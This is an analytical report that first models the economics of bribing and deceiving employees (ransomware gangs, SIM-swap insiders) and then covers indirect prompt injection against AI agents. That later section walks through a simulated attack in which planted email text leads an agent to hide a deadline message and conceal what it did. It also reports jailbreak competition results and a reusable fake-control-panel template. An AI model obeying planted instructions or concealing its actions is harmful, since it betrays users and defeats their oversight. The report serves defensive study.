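An employee considering a bribe can weigh the money against the risk of prison or losing their job, so a higher chance of getting caught or a harsher sentence makes the offer less attractive. A deceived employee doesn't weigh these things, because they think they are helping a colleague who can't log in. If Clorox's help-desk agents believed the caller, longer sentences for selling passwords would not have changed what they did.

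Employers can still punish carelessness, and the risk of being fired gives representatives a reason not to skip identity checks. That risk could have helped at Tracfone and US Mobile, where some representatives forgot to check. It would not have helped at T-Mobile, where representatives used the same checks in the same order for all ten callers, and every impostor passed the last one.

Harsh punishment can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. An agent who becomes suspicious ten minutes after a call can warn the security team while there is still time to lock the account. If they expect to be fired for the mistake, they may keep quiet and hope the caller was genuine.

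Penalties may work better on the company that runs the help desk than on individual agents, who usually have no say in how the reset system works. Cognizant could agree with its client to stop agents from resetting a password until a tool has confirmed the caller's identity, and the prospect of paying $380 million gives it a strong reason to do so.

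## When a bribe pays, and what raises its price

An employee who understands a bribe offer can weigh the money against the risk of getting caught. Economists have modelled this choice at least since *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which examined how to pay police officers, auditors and other enforcers whom offenders might bribe.

Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of slides for an economics course at MIT, writes out their condition. An official earns a wage w and could earn v in another job. If the official takes a bribe b, there is a probability p of losing the job and falling back on v. Otherwise the official keeps both the wage and the bribe. Taking the bribe and refusing it are equally attractive when

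w = pv + (1 − p)(b + w), or b = p(w − v) / (1 − p).

Suppose a job pays $10,000 more than the official's next best option. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, any bribe above about $1,100 is worth taking, but if the chance is 50%, the bribe must exceed $10,000.

This version leaves out prison, conscience and the risk that the briber won't pay. Adding them gives a rule for the cases in this report. An insider accepts when

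tB > pL + m

where:

- B is the sum the recruiter promises
- t is the chance that the insider actually gets paid
- p is the chance of getting caught
- L is what the insider loses if caught, including the job, any time in prison and any money a court orders them to repay
- m is the value the insider puts on not betraying their employer.

The rule is crude because it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $10,000, although many people would find the first much more frightening. It also puts a price on loyalty, which some people would not sell at all.

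Nobody can measure these terms directly, but the known cases give rough limits. Defiore earned $2,325 for moving phone numbers and later had to repay $77,417.50. If he had known about that debt, trusted his partner to pay and cared nothing for his employer, the bribes would have been worth taking only if his chance of getting caught was below 3%. He may have thought it was, but he probably also didn't know how much his partner's group would steal. The Tesla employee turned down $500,000. If he thought there was an even chance that Kriuchkov's group would pay him, avoiding the risk and staying loyal were together worth at least $250,000 to him.

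### When the outsider makes a profit

The outsider has to offer enough to tempt the insider and still expect to come out ahead. Kriuchkov claimed that his group expected $4 million from Tesla. It would pay $1 million to the employee, $250,000 to Kriuchkov, and $250,000 for the malware. If the group owed this $1.5 million whether or not Tesla paid, it would need a 37.5% chance of payment to break even. This calculation leaves out the boss's $2 million, which would come out of the proceeds.

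The 37.5% figure also holds only if the malware always works. If only half of such attacks reached a ransom demand, 75% of the victims who received one would have to pay.

In 2020 this would have been a good bet. An average of about 70% of cases handled by Coveware, a company that helps extortion victims respond, ended in a payment that year, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, a report from its parent company, Veeam. Kriuchkov's group planned to threaten to publish Tesla's data, and NetSec.News reports that 74.8% of Coveware's clients who faced such threats in the third quarter of 2020 paid.

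The overall payment rate had fallen to 23% by the third quarter of 2025, according to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025). It reached a record low of 19% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a later edition of Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a slight rise in the third quarter, when nearly 80% of cases still ended without a payment.

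The table applies these rates to the Tesla group's budget. In the last column, the employee gets 25% of the ransom instead of a fixed sum, which comes to the same $1 million if the victim pays $4 million and nothing if it refuses.

| Period | Victims who paid | Group's expected result with a fixed $1 million bribe | Group's expected result with a 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 69.75% | $1.29 million profit | $1.59 million profit |
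| Third quarter of 2025 | 23% | $580,000 loss | $190,000 profit |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 19% | $740,000 loss | $70,000 profit |

If the insider gets 25% of any ransom, the group keeps $3 million and has only $500,000 in fixed costs, so it breaks even when victims pay 16.7% of the time.

### Why a share of the ransom moves the risk to the insider

The group's gain in the last column comes entirely from the employee. At a 23% payment rate, a share that would pay $1 million is worth $230,000 on average, so the employee's expected income falls by $770,000 and the group is better off by that amount. The employee still faces the full risk of prison, because installing the malware is a crime whether or not the victim pays.

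In the model, a share lowers t because the insider gets paid only if the victim pays and the gang then keeps its promise. If 23% of victims pay, a recruiter offering a share has to promise more than four times as much to match a guaranteed payment, even if the insider trusts the gang completely. This may partly explain why gangs advertise large conditional sums, while the insiders in confirmed cases received a few thousand dollars in cash.

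Medusa offered the BBC's Joe Tidy 25% of any ransom. The median payment among Coveware's clients at the time was $140,000, so his share of a ransom that size would be $35,000. With a 23% chance that the ransom is paid, the offer would be worth about $8,050. That falls within the $3,000 to $15,000 that Check Point found advertisers typically offer for one-time access or specific information.

Medusa also offered a deposit of about $55,000, which Tidy would have kept even if the BBC refused to pay. If the deposit came on top of his share, Medusa would have needed a ransom of about $319,000 to break even at a 23% payment rate. That is more than twice the median, so the offer made sense only if Medusa thought the BBC could pay far more than usual, or if the gang never meant to hand over the deposit.

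A quarter of the ransom is also a small share compared with what affiliates, who carry out a gang's attacks, receive. They usually keep 70% to 80%, and a new gang called The Gentlemen attracted them by offering 90%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). Affiliates do more of the work, but they can also choose between gangs. An insider who has never sold access before may have only one offer and not know what others receive.

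### Why averages can mislead for large victims

Tesla and the BBC are much larger than Coveware's median victim in the third quarter of 2025, which had 362 employees. Coveware says that gangs that target large companies spend much more per attack and demand higher ransoms, but get paid less often than average. If only 10% of large victims paid, the Tesla group would need a ransom of $15 million to cover its $1.5 million in costs.

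Some large organisations have publicly refused to pay. Stadler Rail, a Swiss train maker, rejected a demand for $12.3 million, and the state government of Berlin also refused, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

A few very large payments can also distort the average. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), the average payment in the second quarter of 2026 was $1,880,612 and the median was $150,000, largely because some law firms paid heavily to keep clients' records private. An insider offered a 25% share would value it at about $89,000 using the average, but about $7,100 using the median.

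Even the median ransom is unstable. It was $300,750 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026), then halved, then rose to $400,000 in the third quarter. Veeam also reports that the size of a ransom depends more on how much the attack harms the victim than on the victim's size. So a recruiter who estimates the ransom at 1% of a company's revenue, as Medusa's did, is probably guessing.

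The share of victims who pay also depends on the kind of attack. When gangs stole data but encrypted nothing, 15% of Coveware's clients paid in the second quarter of 2026. Such attacks are the closest match to the Tesla plan, and that rate is below the 16.7% that the group would need even if it paid the employee a share.

The payment rate also depends on who is counted. Veeam warns that Coveware's data comes from its own cases and is not a representative sample of victims. Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, estimates a rate of 28% for 2025, according to Help Net Security. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid. At that rate, the Tesla group would make a profit even with a fixed bribe. Coveware's figures are best for showing the direction of change, since they cover its own cases over several years.

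### Why gangs turn to bribes when fewer victims pay

Coveware thinks gangs have started bribing employees because fewer victims are paying, although that should make a bribe a worse investment.

Coveware says that a decade ago, access to company networks was cheap and plentiful, and gangs had few expenses because they wrote the malware, carried out the attacks and negotiated themselves. As companies got better at restoring their data from backups, gangs began stealing the data too and recruited affiliates to attack more victims. This brought new costs, such as buying access, storing stolen data and running websites to publish it, and affiliates demanded larger cuts. With higher costs and fewer paying victims, gangs need bigger ransoms, so they go after large companies. These companies usually have good basic security, and deceiving or bribing staff is often the only way in, according to Coveware.

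This explains why a gang might choose a bribe over other methods for a particular target. It is less convincing as an explanation of when gangs began to recruit insiders. Coveware treats Medusa's approach to the BBC as a notable departure for a ransomware gang, but gangs were already interested in insiders when extortion was still very profitable. Kriuchkov made his offer in 2020, when about 70% of Coveware's clients paid, and LockBit advertised for insiders in 2021, when about half did. Falling payments may have made gangs more interested, but one approach to a journalist is weak evidence of a trend.

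Outsiders can also buy access from a broker instead of bribing an insider. Basic access to a company's network sold for under $500 by the third quarter of 2026, down from about $1,427 in early 2023, according to research by the security company ZeroFox reported in Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026). Administrator credentials for a company's whole Windows network averaged about $8,000, close to the value of a 25% share of the median ransom in the third quarter of 2025 ($8,050). A broker also won't report the buyer to an employer, as an insider might. A bribe makes more sense when no broker is selling access to the company a gang wants, or when the gang has no cash and can only promise a share of the ransom.

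Deception can be cheaper than bribery, since a deceived employee doesn't need to be paid. Phishing and other social engineering were the most common way into the networks of Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026. A control that makes bribery more expensive may therefore lead some outsiders to deceive staff instead.

### What it costs the outsider to be reported

A recruiter also has to consider the people who say no. If each person approached reports the offer with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that nobody has reported it after k approaches is

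(1 − r)^k

If r is 10%, the chance that nobody reports is 90% after one approach, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. Even if only one employee in a hundred reports, a recruiter who texts 300 people has about a 5% chance of going unreported.

The recruiter needs only one person to accept before anyone reports the offer. Suppose each person accepts with probability a, reports with probability r, and otherwise ignores the message. The chance that an acceptance comes first is a / (a + r). If 2% accept and 10% report, that chance is one in six. Doubling the reporting rate to 20% cuts it to one in eleven.

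Reporting is most effective against recruiters who have to meet the insider or can't easily hide who they are. Kriuchkov spent about nine months in custody after the Tesla employee reported him. Whoever texted T-Mobile staff in 2024 could switch to another phone number if reported. The main risk to a recruiter like that is that the company may warn its staff and look more closely at recent SIM swaps.

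The formula also assumes that employees decide separately. If one person reports an offer and the company tells everyone else, r rises for the next approach. If several colleagues already take bribes, r may fall. Olken shows how this can trap an organisation in corruption, using the assumption that the chance of detection is 1 − c, where c is the share of people who are corrupt. When 10% are corrupt, a wage advantage of about $1,100 is enough to deter someone from taking a $10,000 bribe. When half are corrupt, the wage advantage must be $10,000. A short crackdown could therefore have lasting effects if it reduces the corrupt share from half to 10%. Fahd asked his first recruit at AT&T to bring in colleagues, which would have increased that share.

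### Reducing what an insider can sell

Least privilege mainly lowers B. An outsider won't knowingly pay more for an employee's access than they expect to earn from it, and they can expect to earn less from an employee who can do less. Least privilege doesn't change the insider's loyalty or chance of getting caught.

The known cases are consistent with this, but they don't test it. Defiore and the C&M developer received similar sums, although the developer's access led to far larger losses. Outsiders evidently pay what the insider will accept, which may be much less than the access is worth. Cutting an employee's permissions therefore protects the company only if it reduces the outsider's expected gain below what the employee would accept, or leaves too little access to do serious damage.

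Under two-person approval, an outsider has to split the bribe between two people or find more money, and each additional person approached could report the attempt. If 10% of employees would accept a bribe and the two decide independently, both would accept in only 1% of pairs.

But two colleagues often do not decide independently. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) models an employer, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the supervisor inspects a sample and reports to the employer. If nobody can pay the supervisor secretly, a fixed salary is enough to get an honest report, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. If the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the two do better by hiding the faults and sharing the gain, and the supervisor is then useless to an employer who has no other information about quality.

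Tirole notes that such rewards are usually not money. People who work together for years can exchange favours and trust each other to return them, so long relationships make collusion easier. He suggests this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. He also cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and that managers struggled to get reliable information from them. For a sensitive action such as a large transfer, the second approver should therefore come from another team, and the pairs of approvers should change over time.

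*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a simpler deal in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance to stop checking. That would be hard to spot in an approval system, because a bribed approver and a busy one may both approve everything. A company could expose both by occasionally slipping in test requests that nobody should approve.

### Raising the chance of getting caught

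Alerts on unusual volume raise p, especially for insiders who repeat the same action many times. AT&T discovered Fahd's scheme through a surge of unlocks at one call centre. Alerts also limit what an outsider can earn from each insider, because an employee who stays below the threshold can perform fewer actions. They help little against an insider who needs to act only once.

The best evidence that monitoring reduces corruption comes from government. Olken ran an experiment in Indonesian villages building roads with public money. He told some villages that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. His team then took core samples from the roads, asked suppliers about prices and interviewed villagers about wages to estimate what the roads had really cost.

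About 28% of the reported spending on the roads was missing in villages without the extra audits, and about 19% in villages with them. The audits reduced missing spending by an estimated 8 percentage points or so, though the estimate was smaller and statistically uncertain in one version of the analysis. They also made relatives of the project's head about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it, compared with other villagers. The auditors checked the accounts and the construction site but not who had been hired, so some officials may have switched to a benefit that nobody was checking. Fahd similarly switched methods when AT&T changed its unlocking system, and began paying employees to install malware.

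Olken also asks why so much money went missing when an audit was certain. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which do not prove theft. In the model, p is the chance of getting caught with enough evidence to bring a penalty. A guaranteed audit doesn't raise p to 1, and neither does an alert that nobody investigates.

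These officials were stealing for themselves, and no outsider had recruited them. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the chance of getting caught, but it can't show how much a carrier would gain from monitoring its shops.

### Pay and prosecution

Higher pay raises L because a dismissed employee has more to lose, but its effect depends on p, so it is an expensive deterrent when p is low. Suppose a company gives 1,000 call agents a $5,000 annual raise, and a corrupt agent has a 10% chance of losing one year of it. The raise costs the company $5 million a year but increases the smallest bribe an agent would accept by only $500. For an agent who already stands to lose $50,000, increasing the chance of getting caught from 10% to 20% adds $5,000 to that minimum.

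A study of hospitals in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), which Olken describes, supports the idea that pay and monitoring work together. The city began a crackdown on corruption in 1996, and the researchers compared what hospitals paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by 14.6% in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, then rose to 9.7% below the original level as monitoring eased. Hospitals with better-paid purchasing officers paid significantly lower prices only in this later period.

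In the model, pay does the most to deter theft when monitoring is moderate. An officer nobody is watching can steal without risking a good salary, while even a badly paid officer may be afraid to steal if monitoring is intense enough. Most companies probably fall between these extremes.

Prosecution also raises L. *On the economic incentives for taking bribes*, a statistical study of public officials, found less bribe-taking where conviction was more likely and punishment more severe, and more where officials earned little compared with private-sector workers. High unemployment also increased bribe-taking, although the model would imply the reverse, since losing a job is worse when it is hard to find another. Financial need may outweigh the fear of losing a job, in which case the model misses something important about low-paid staff.

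Long prison sentences may also do little to deter employees who don't know about them or expect them to come years later. Carter lost his job at AT&T in 2019 and went to prison in 2026. Quick dismissal is a smaller penalty, but colleagues are more likely to notice it.

### Reporting, rewards and loyalty

Making reporting easy raises r, and it also raises p if colleagues can report someone who has accepted a bribe. Easy reporting costs little compared with higher pay. Employees need to know whom to tell, and to believe that they won't get into trouble for having been approached.

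A reward for reporting makes r higher still. It also adds to the right side of the inequality, because an employee who accepts the bribe gives up the reward. The reward can be smaller than the bribe. If an offer is worth $8,050 on average and the risk and loyalty together count for $7,000 against it, a reward of just over $1,050 changes the employee's decision.

Large rewards also give people a reason to invent offers or entrap colleagues. A company can reduce this risk by paying only for reports with evidence, such as saved messages. Neither the Tesla case nor the corruption studies above test rewards, and the Tesla employee reported without asking for one.

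Tesla's employee also acted partly from a sense of obligation to his employer, which m represents. A serious objection to monitoring is that employees who feel their company treats them as suspects may become less loyal, so a control that raises p can lower m. For an employee with $50,000 to lose, monitoring that raises the chance of getting caught by two percentage points adds $1,000 to pL. If resentment lowers m by more than that, the monitoring makes bribery more attractive.

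In Indonesia and Buenos Aires, monitoring reduced corruption overall, so any resentment it caused did not cancel the effect. But the Buenos Aires study covered only 16 months of the crackdown, and the Indonesian audits covered single building projects. Resentment might take longer to build up, and might matter more in a company that relies on staff to report approaches voluntarily. Alerts on specific actions, such as SIM swaps or password resets, seem less likely to cause resentment than software that reads employees' messages or records their screens all day. Such alerts also cover the actions an outsider would pay for.

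## AI agents turned by instructions hidden in what they read

The economics of bribery don't apply when an AI agent mistakes an outsider's text for an instruction, because the outsider pays nothing and the agent has no salary to lose. The closest human case is a help-desk worker who resets a password for an impostor. But an outsider can often manipulate an agent without posing as anyone or starting a conversation, by leaving text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, web page or code comment.

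### From an email to an action

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a simulated attack on an agent that looks after someone's email. It works like this:

1. The user asks the agent to check for urgent messages. The agent has permission to read the mailbox and to mark messages as read.
2. The agent fetches the recent messages. One is a fake marketing email in which the attacker has hidden an instruction to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.
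3. The software that runs the agent adds the emails to the text the model already has, which includes its standing instructions and the user's request. The model receives all of it in one stream.
4. The model treats the attacker's sentence as part of its job and issues a command to mark the deadline message as read. The mail system carries out the command because the agent has permission to do this.
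5. The agent gives the user a normal-looking summary, and the user misses the deadline.

The mail system's log shows only an authorised agent marking a message as read, which it does all day.

The flaw lies in the third step. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text before it. Developers label the parts of that text and train the model to give their own instructions priority, but the model has no separate channel for instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model may follow it.

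Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the outsider has no direct contact with the agent, whereas in a direct attack the attacker talks to the agent.

### The confused deputy

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to any file in a protected directory because it recorded statistics there, according to Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)*. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. When one user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the protected directory, the compiler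 overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Hardy explained that a compiler could be tricked this way because it ran "with authority stemming from two sources" (quoted in lecture slides from Aarhus University, 2023). The user gave it some permissions and the company Tymshare gave it others, and it used Tymshare's to do what the user asked.

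According to the slides, the obvious fixes fail. Barring the compiler from writing outside the user's own directory would block users who sometimes have good reasons to save files elsewhere. Barring it from writing to the billing file would leave any other sensitive files in that directory exposed, and a compiler's author can't be expected to know about all of them.

Hardy concluded that computers needed "capabilities". A capability identifies a file and carries the permission to use it, so a user who wants a program to write to a particular file has to give it the permission along with the name. Tymshare's customer had no permission to change the billing file, so the customer could not have given it to the program.

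An email agent is in a similar position, since it can use its own permissions to carry out a stranger's request. Tymshare's compiler could tell a file name from a command, but a language model can confuse the two, which is why David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

His article, published in December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, so he thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. He advises organisations to plan for the remaining risk and, if they can't tolerate it, to consider not using a language model for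 the job. OpenAI also admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

This argument is about guarantees, so it is consistent with tests showing that some models are much harder to fool than others.

### Demonstrations and victims

Researchers have repeatedly shown that prompt injection works on products in ordinary use. Dziemian and colleagues cite several such demonstrations by Johann Rehberger and others. They also cite research on instructions planted in code repositories for coding tools to read, and on attacks that copy themselves from one agent to another.

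A demonstration proves that a product had a weakness, but not that criminals used it or that a customer lost anything, so it is a different kind of evidence from a theft like the one at C&M. David C recalled that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He warned that a similar wave of breaches may follow if companies build AI into their products just as carelessly.

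Real attacks may also be hard to count. If the agent hides what it did, the user has nothing to report, and the log looks normal. The most detailed figures therefore come from tests in which people or programs attack simulated agents. Most of these tests report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants, but they define attempts and successes differently.

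### The 2025 competition

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, hosted the contest, and the UK's AI Security Institute was among the sponsors. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and their tools only appeared to send money or open records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded.

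Participants could talk to the agent directly or plant text in material it would read, such as a system log entry. An attempt succeeded if the agent violated its policy, for example by leaking private data or taking a forbidden action. An automated judge made the first decision, and human experts could review appeals.

| What the attacker achieved | Success rate when talking to the agent | Success rate with planted text |
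|---|---|---|
| Leak of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted text succeeded more often than conversation in every category with figures for both, and the gap was widest for actions, which matter most when an agent holds permissions. Participants chose their own methods, however, and may have planted text mainly in scenarios where it was likely to work. The table is good evidence that planted text is dangerous, but weaker evidence that it is almost five times as effective as conversation.

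These percentages also look high given that 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. The competition's organisers divided successes by user sessions, and a session could presumably include several attempts.

### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan's next large contest dealt only with planted text and made it harder for attackers to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues describe 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools such as email and home controls, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In each scenario the attacker controlled one piece of text, such as a comment or configuration file in some coding scenarios and an advertisement or web page sidebar in some computer scenarios.

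In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, such as inserting a backdoor while fixing a bug. An AI judge then scored the agent's final message to the user, which had to conceal both the planted text and the action. Nine of the 41 scenarios used only one check.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The attempts include every distinct try, even those that participants saw fail and never submitted for judging. The success rate would be 12.8% if only the 67,634 submitted attacks were counted.

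Each of the 13 models was vulnerable to some attacks. The attack success rate was highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, and lowest against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. At least one attack on Opus 4.5 still succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

Participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which command they needed the agent to issue, advantages an outsider would normally lack. The researchers therefore call their results an upper bound on how often a single planted text would work, and they warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use. However, a real attacker could follow up after seeing how the agent responded, which participants could not do within an attempt. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Reasoning helped the Kimi K2 model a little when successful attacks were later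 rerun on it, with 35% succeeding without reasoning and 30% with it.

The contest also showed that an attack on one agent can work on others. One participant wrote a template that presents the situation as a simulation and offers the model a fake control panel. With very small changes, it succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The researchers also took the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44% to 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's weaker Qwen model never worked on Opus 4.5. An outsider who finds an attack that works on a strong model may therefore be able to use the same attack against many companies' agents.

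More capable models were not reliably safer. The researchers found a weak link between a model's resistance to injection and its score on a hard science test, but the link could easily have been due to chance. They think the developer's training methods matter more.

### Why one model can have several success rates

Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts in the 2026 competition. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the attacks that had worked on at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5. In another Gray Swan test, a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

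These figures are compatible because the competition counted every attempt, including clumsy first tries, while the other two tests used attacks selected for their strength. The figures from those two tests are a better guide to how a company's agent would do against a practised attacker, though they also depend on how often the attacker can try again.

### Results for the newest models

Developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks at release. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a benchmark based on attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The benchmark estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across scenarios.

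The table combines Anthropic's results, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Anthropic's figure, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's figure, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not given |
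| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | Not given |

Attacks succeeded about four times as often against Astra as against Opus 5, but these figures are not directly comparable. The companies probably used different sets of attacks or different settings, since GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model with a figure from both, scored 20.0% in one version of the test and 27.0% in the other. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from the competitions held in early 2026 and tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. The comparisons within each column are more trustworthy, and both show rapid improvement. The success rate was more than two-thirds lower for Astra than for its predecessor, and the drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was proportionally almost as large.

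Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But Anthropic warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some kinds of malicious instructions.

The kind of work an agent does can matter more than the model's age. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, attacks on a coding agent failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reports. The weakness remained in October, when Anthropic released its small model Haiku 5.5. Most of that model's remaining vulnerability on the Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). An agent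 that works through a screen has to take in whatever is on the page, including advertisements and other people's comments.

Opus 5 did best in a web browser, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder suggests in its headline that Anthropic may have solved the problem there. Attackers had hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent about 31% of the time before its safeguards engaged, according to VentureBeat. However, The Decoder says Opus 5 achieved its result in Anthropic's own software, so some of the improvement may come from safeguards around the model.

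The model could also still be vulnerable despite zero failures in 129 scenarios. If 2% of such scenarios had a working attack, a random sample of 129 would miss all of them about 7% of the time. The same model's 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark shows that some attacks still get through.

### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on attacks until it learns to ignore them. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which invents malicious text for the model to practise on. Training also has to keep the model useful, because an agent often should follow instructions in a document. Someone who asks an agent to install a program, for example, wants it to follow the installation guide.

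In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to resist 3.77% of indirect attacks and Astra 0.21%, about an eighteenfold reduction. This test counts each query to the model separately, while the 8.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark covers 15 attempts with attacks that people had already refined. OpenAI also used GPT-Red attacks in both the training and the test, so the internal figure may partly reflect training on one attacker's style. The Gray Swan result is better evidence of how Astra would perform against unfamiliar attackers, and it still shows a large improvement.

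Another of OpenAI's tests gave agents an ordinary browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where messages encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% doesn't estimate how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

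### Marking and filtering the text

Developers can also help the model recognise outside text by marking it. Microsoft does this with a method called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Anthropic advises developers to put pasted text between tags that contain a random ID (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*). An attacker who can't guess the ID can't fake the closing tag to make it look as if the outside text has ended. Tagging takes little effort, but it works only if the model treats the tagged text as outside text, and Anthropic presents it as only one layer of protection.

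Filters try to catch attacks before they do damage. The simplest ones look for known phrases, which David C considers a poor approach because an attacker can reword an instruction in countless ways. More advanced filters use another AI model to judge the text. VentureBeat reports that safeguards around Opus 4.8 reduced the success rate of single attempts against its coding agent from 7.03% to 2.09%. Safeguards helped Opus 4.6 less in graphical computer use, where attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without them and 57.1% with them.

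A filter can instead examine what the agent is about to do. Anthropic has added one that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). This should catch a reworded instruction if it leads to an obviously dangerous command. It would have more trouble with the attacks in the 2026 competition, where the organisers deliberately chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work. An email agent has good reasons to mark messages as read, as a phone salesperson does to replace SIM cards.

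Asking the user to approve important actions is closer to two-person approval. OpenAI tested a policy that told agents when to stop and ask. Unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and those by Astra from 6.8% to 4.3%. The test used confusing instructions and complicated permissions, so it measured mistakes more than manipulation. The policy also relies on the agent to ask, and a planted instruction could tell it not to. Software outside the model can enforce the pause more reliably, although users who receive too many requests may approve them without reading them.

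Monitoring could reveal an attack while the outsider is still working on it. David C recommends recording failed commands, since attackers usually need to refine their text. Participants in the 2026 competition made about 31 attempts for every success. But an outsider with access to the same model can practise in private, so the company might see only one or two well-refined attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models where they had first worked, at least half worked again.

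### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a new defence against old attacks can give a misleadingly good result, because those attacks weren't designed to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined what happens when attackers adapt to the defence. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that such attackers can easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

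The study included a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences. The organisers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, and paired a job from the user with a different job that the attacker wanted done. A human attack counted only if the agent completed both jobs, which is a sensible requirement because an agent that abandons its assigned work may arouse suspicion. The study's automated attacks only had to get the attacker's job done.

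The top prize was $8,000, and whoever found the shortest successful text for a challenge received $200. An outsider who could empty a bank account would have more reason to persist. The participants still beat defences that had looked perfect, which is a strong reason to distrust a test in which no attack from a fixed list succeeds.

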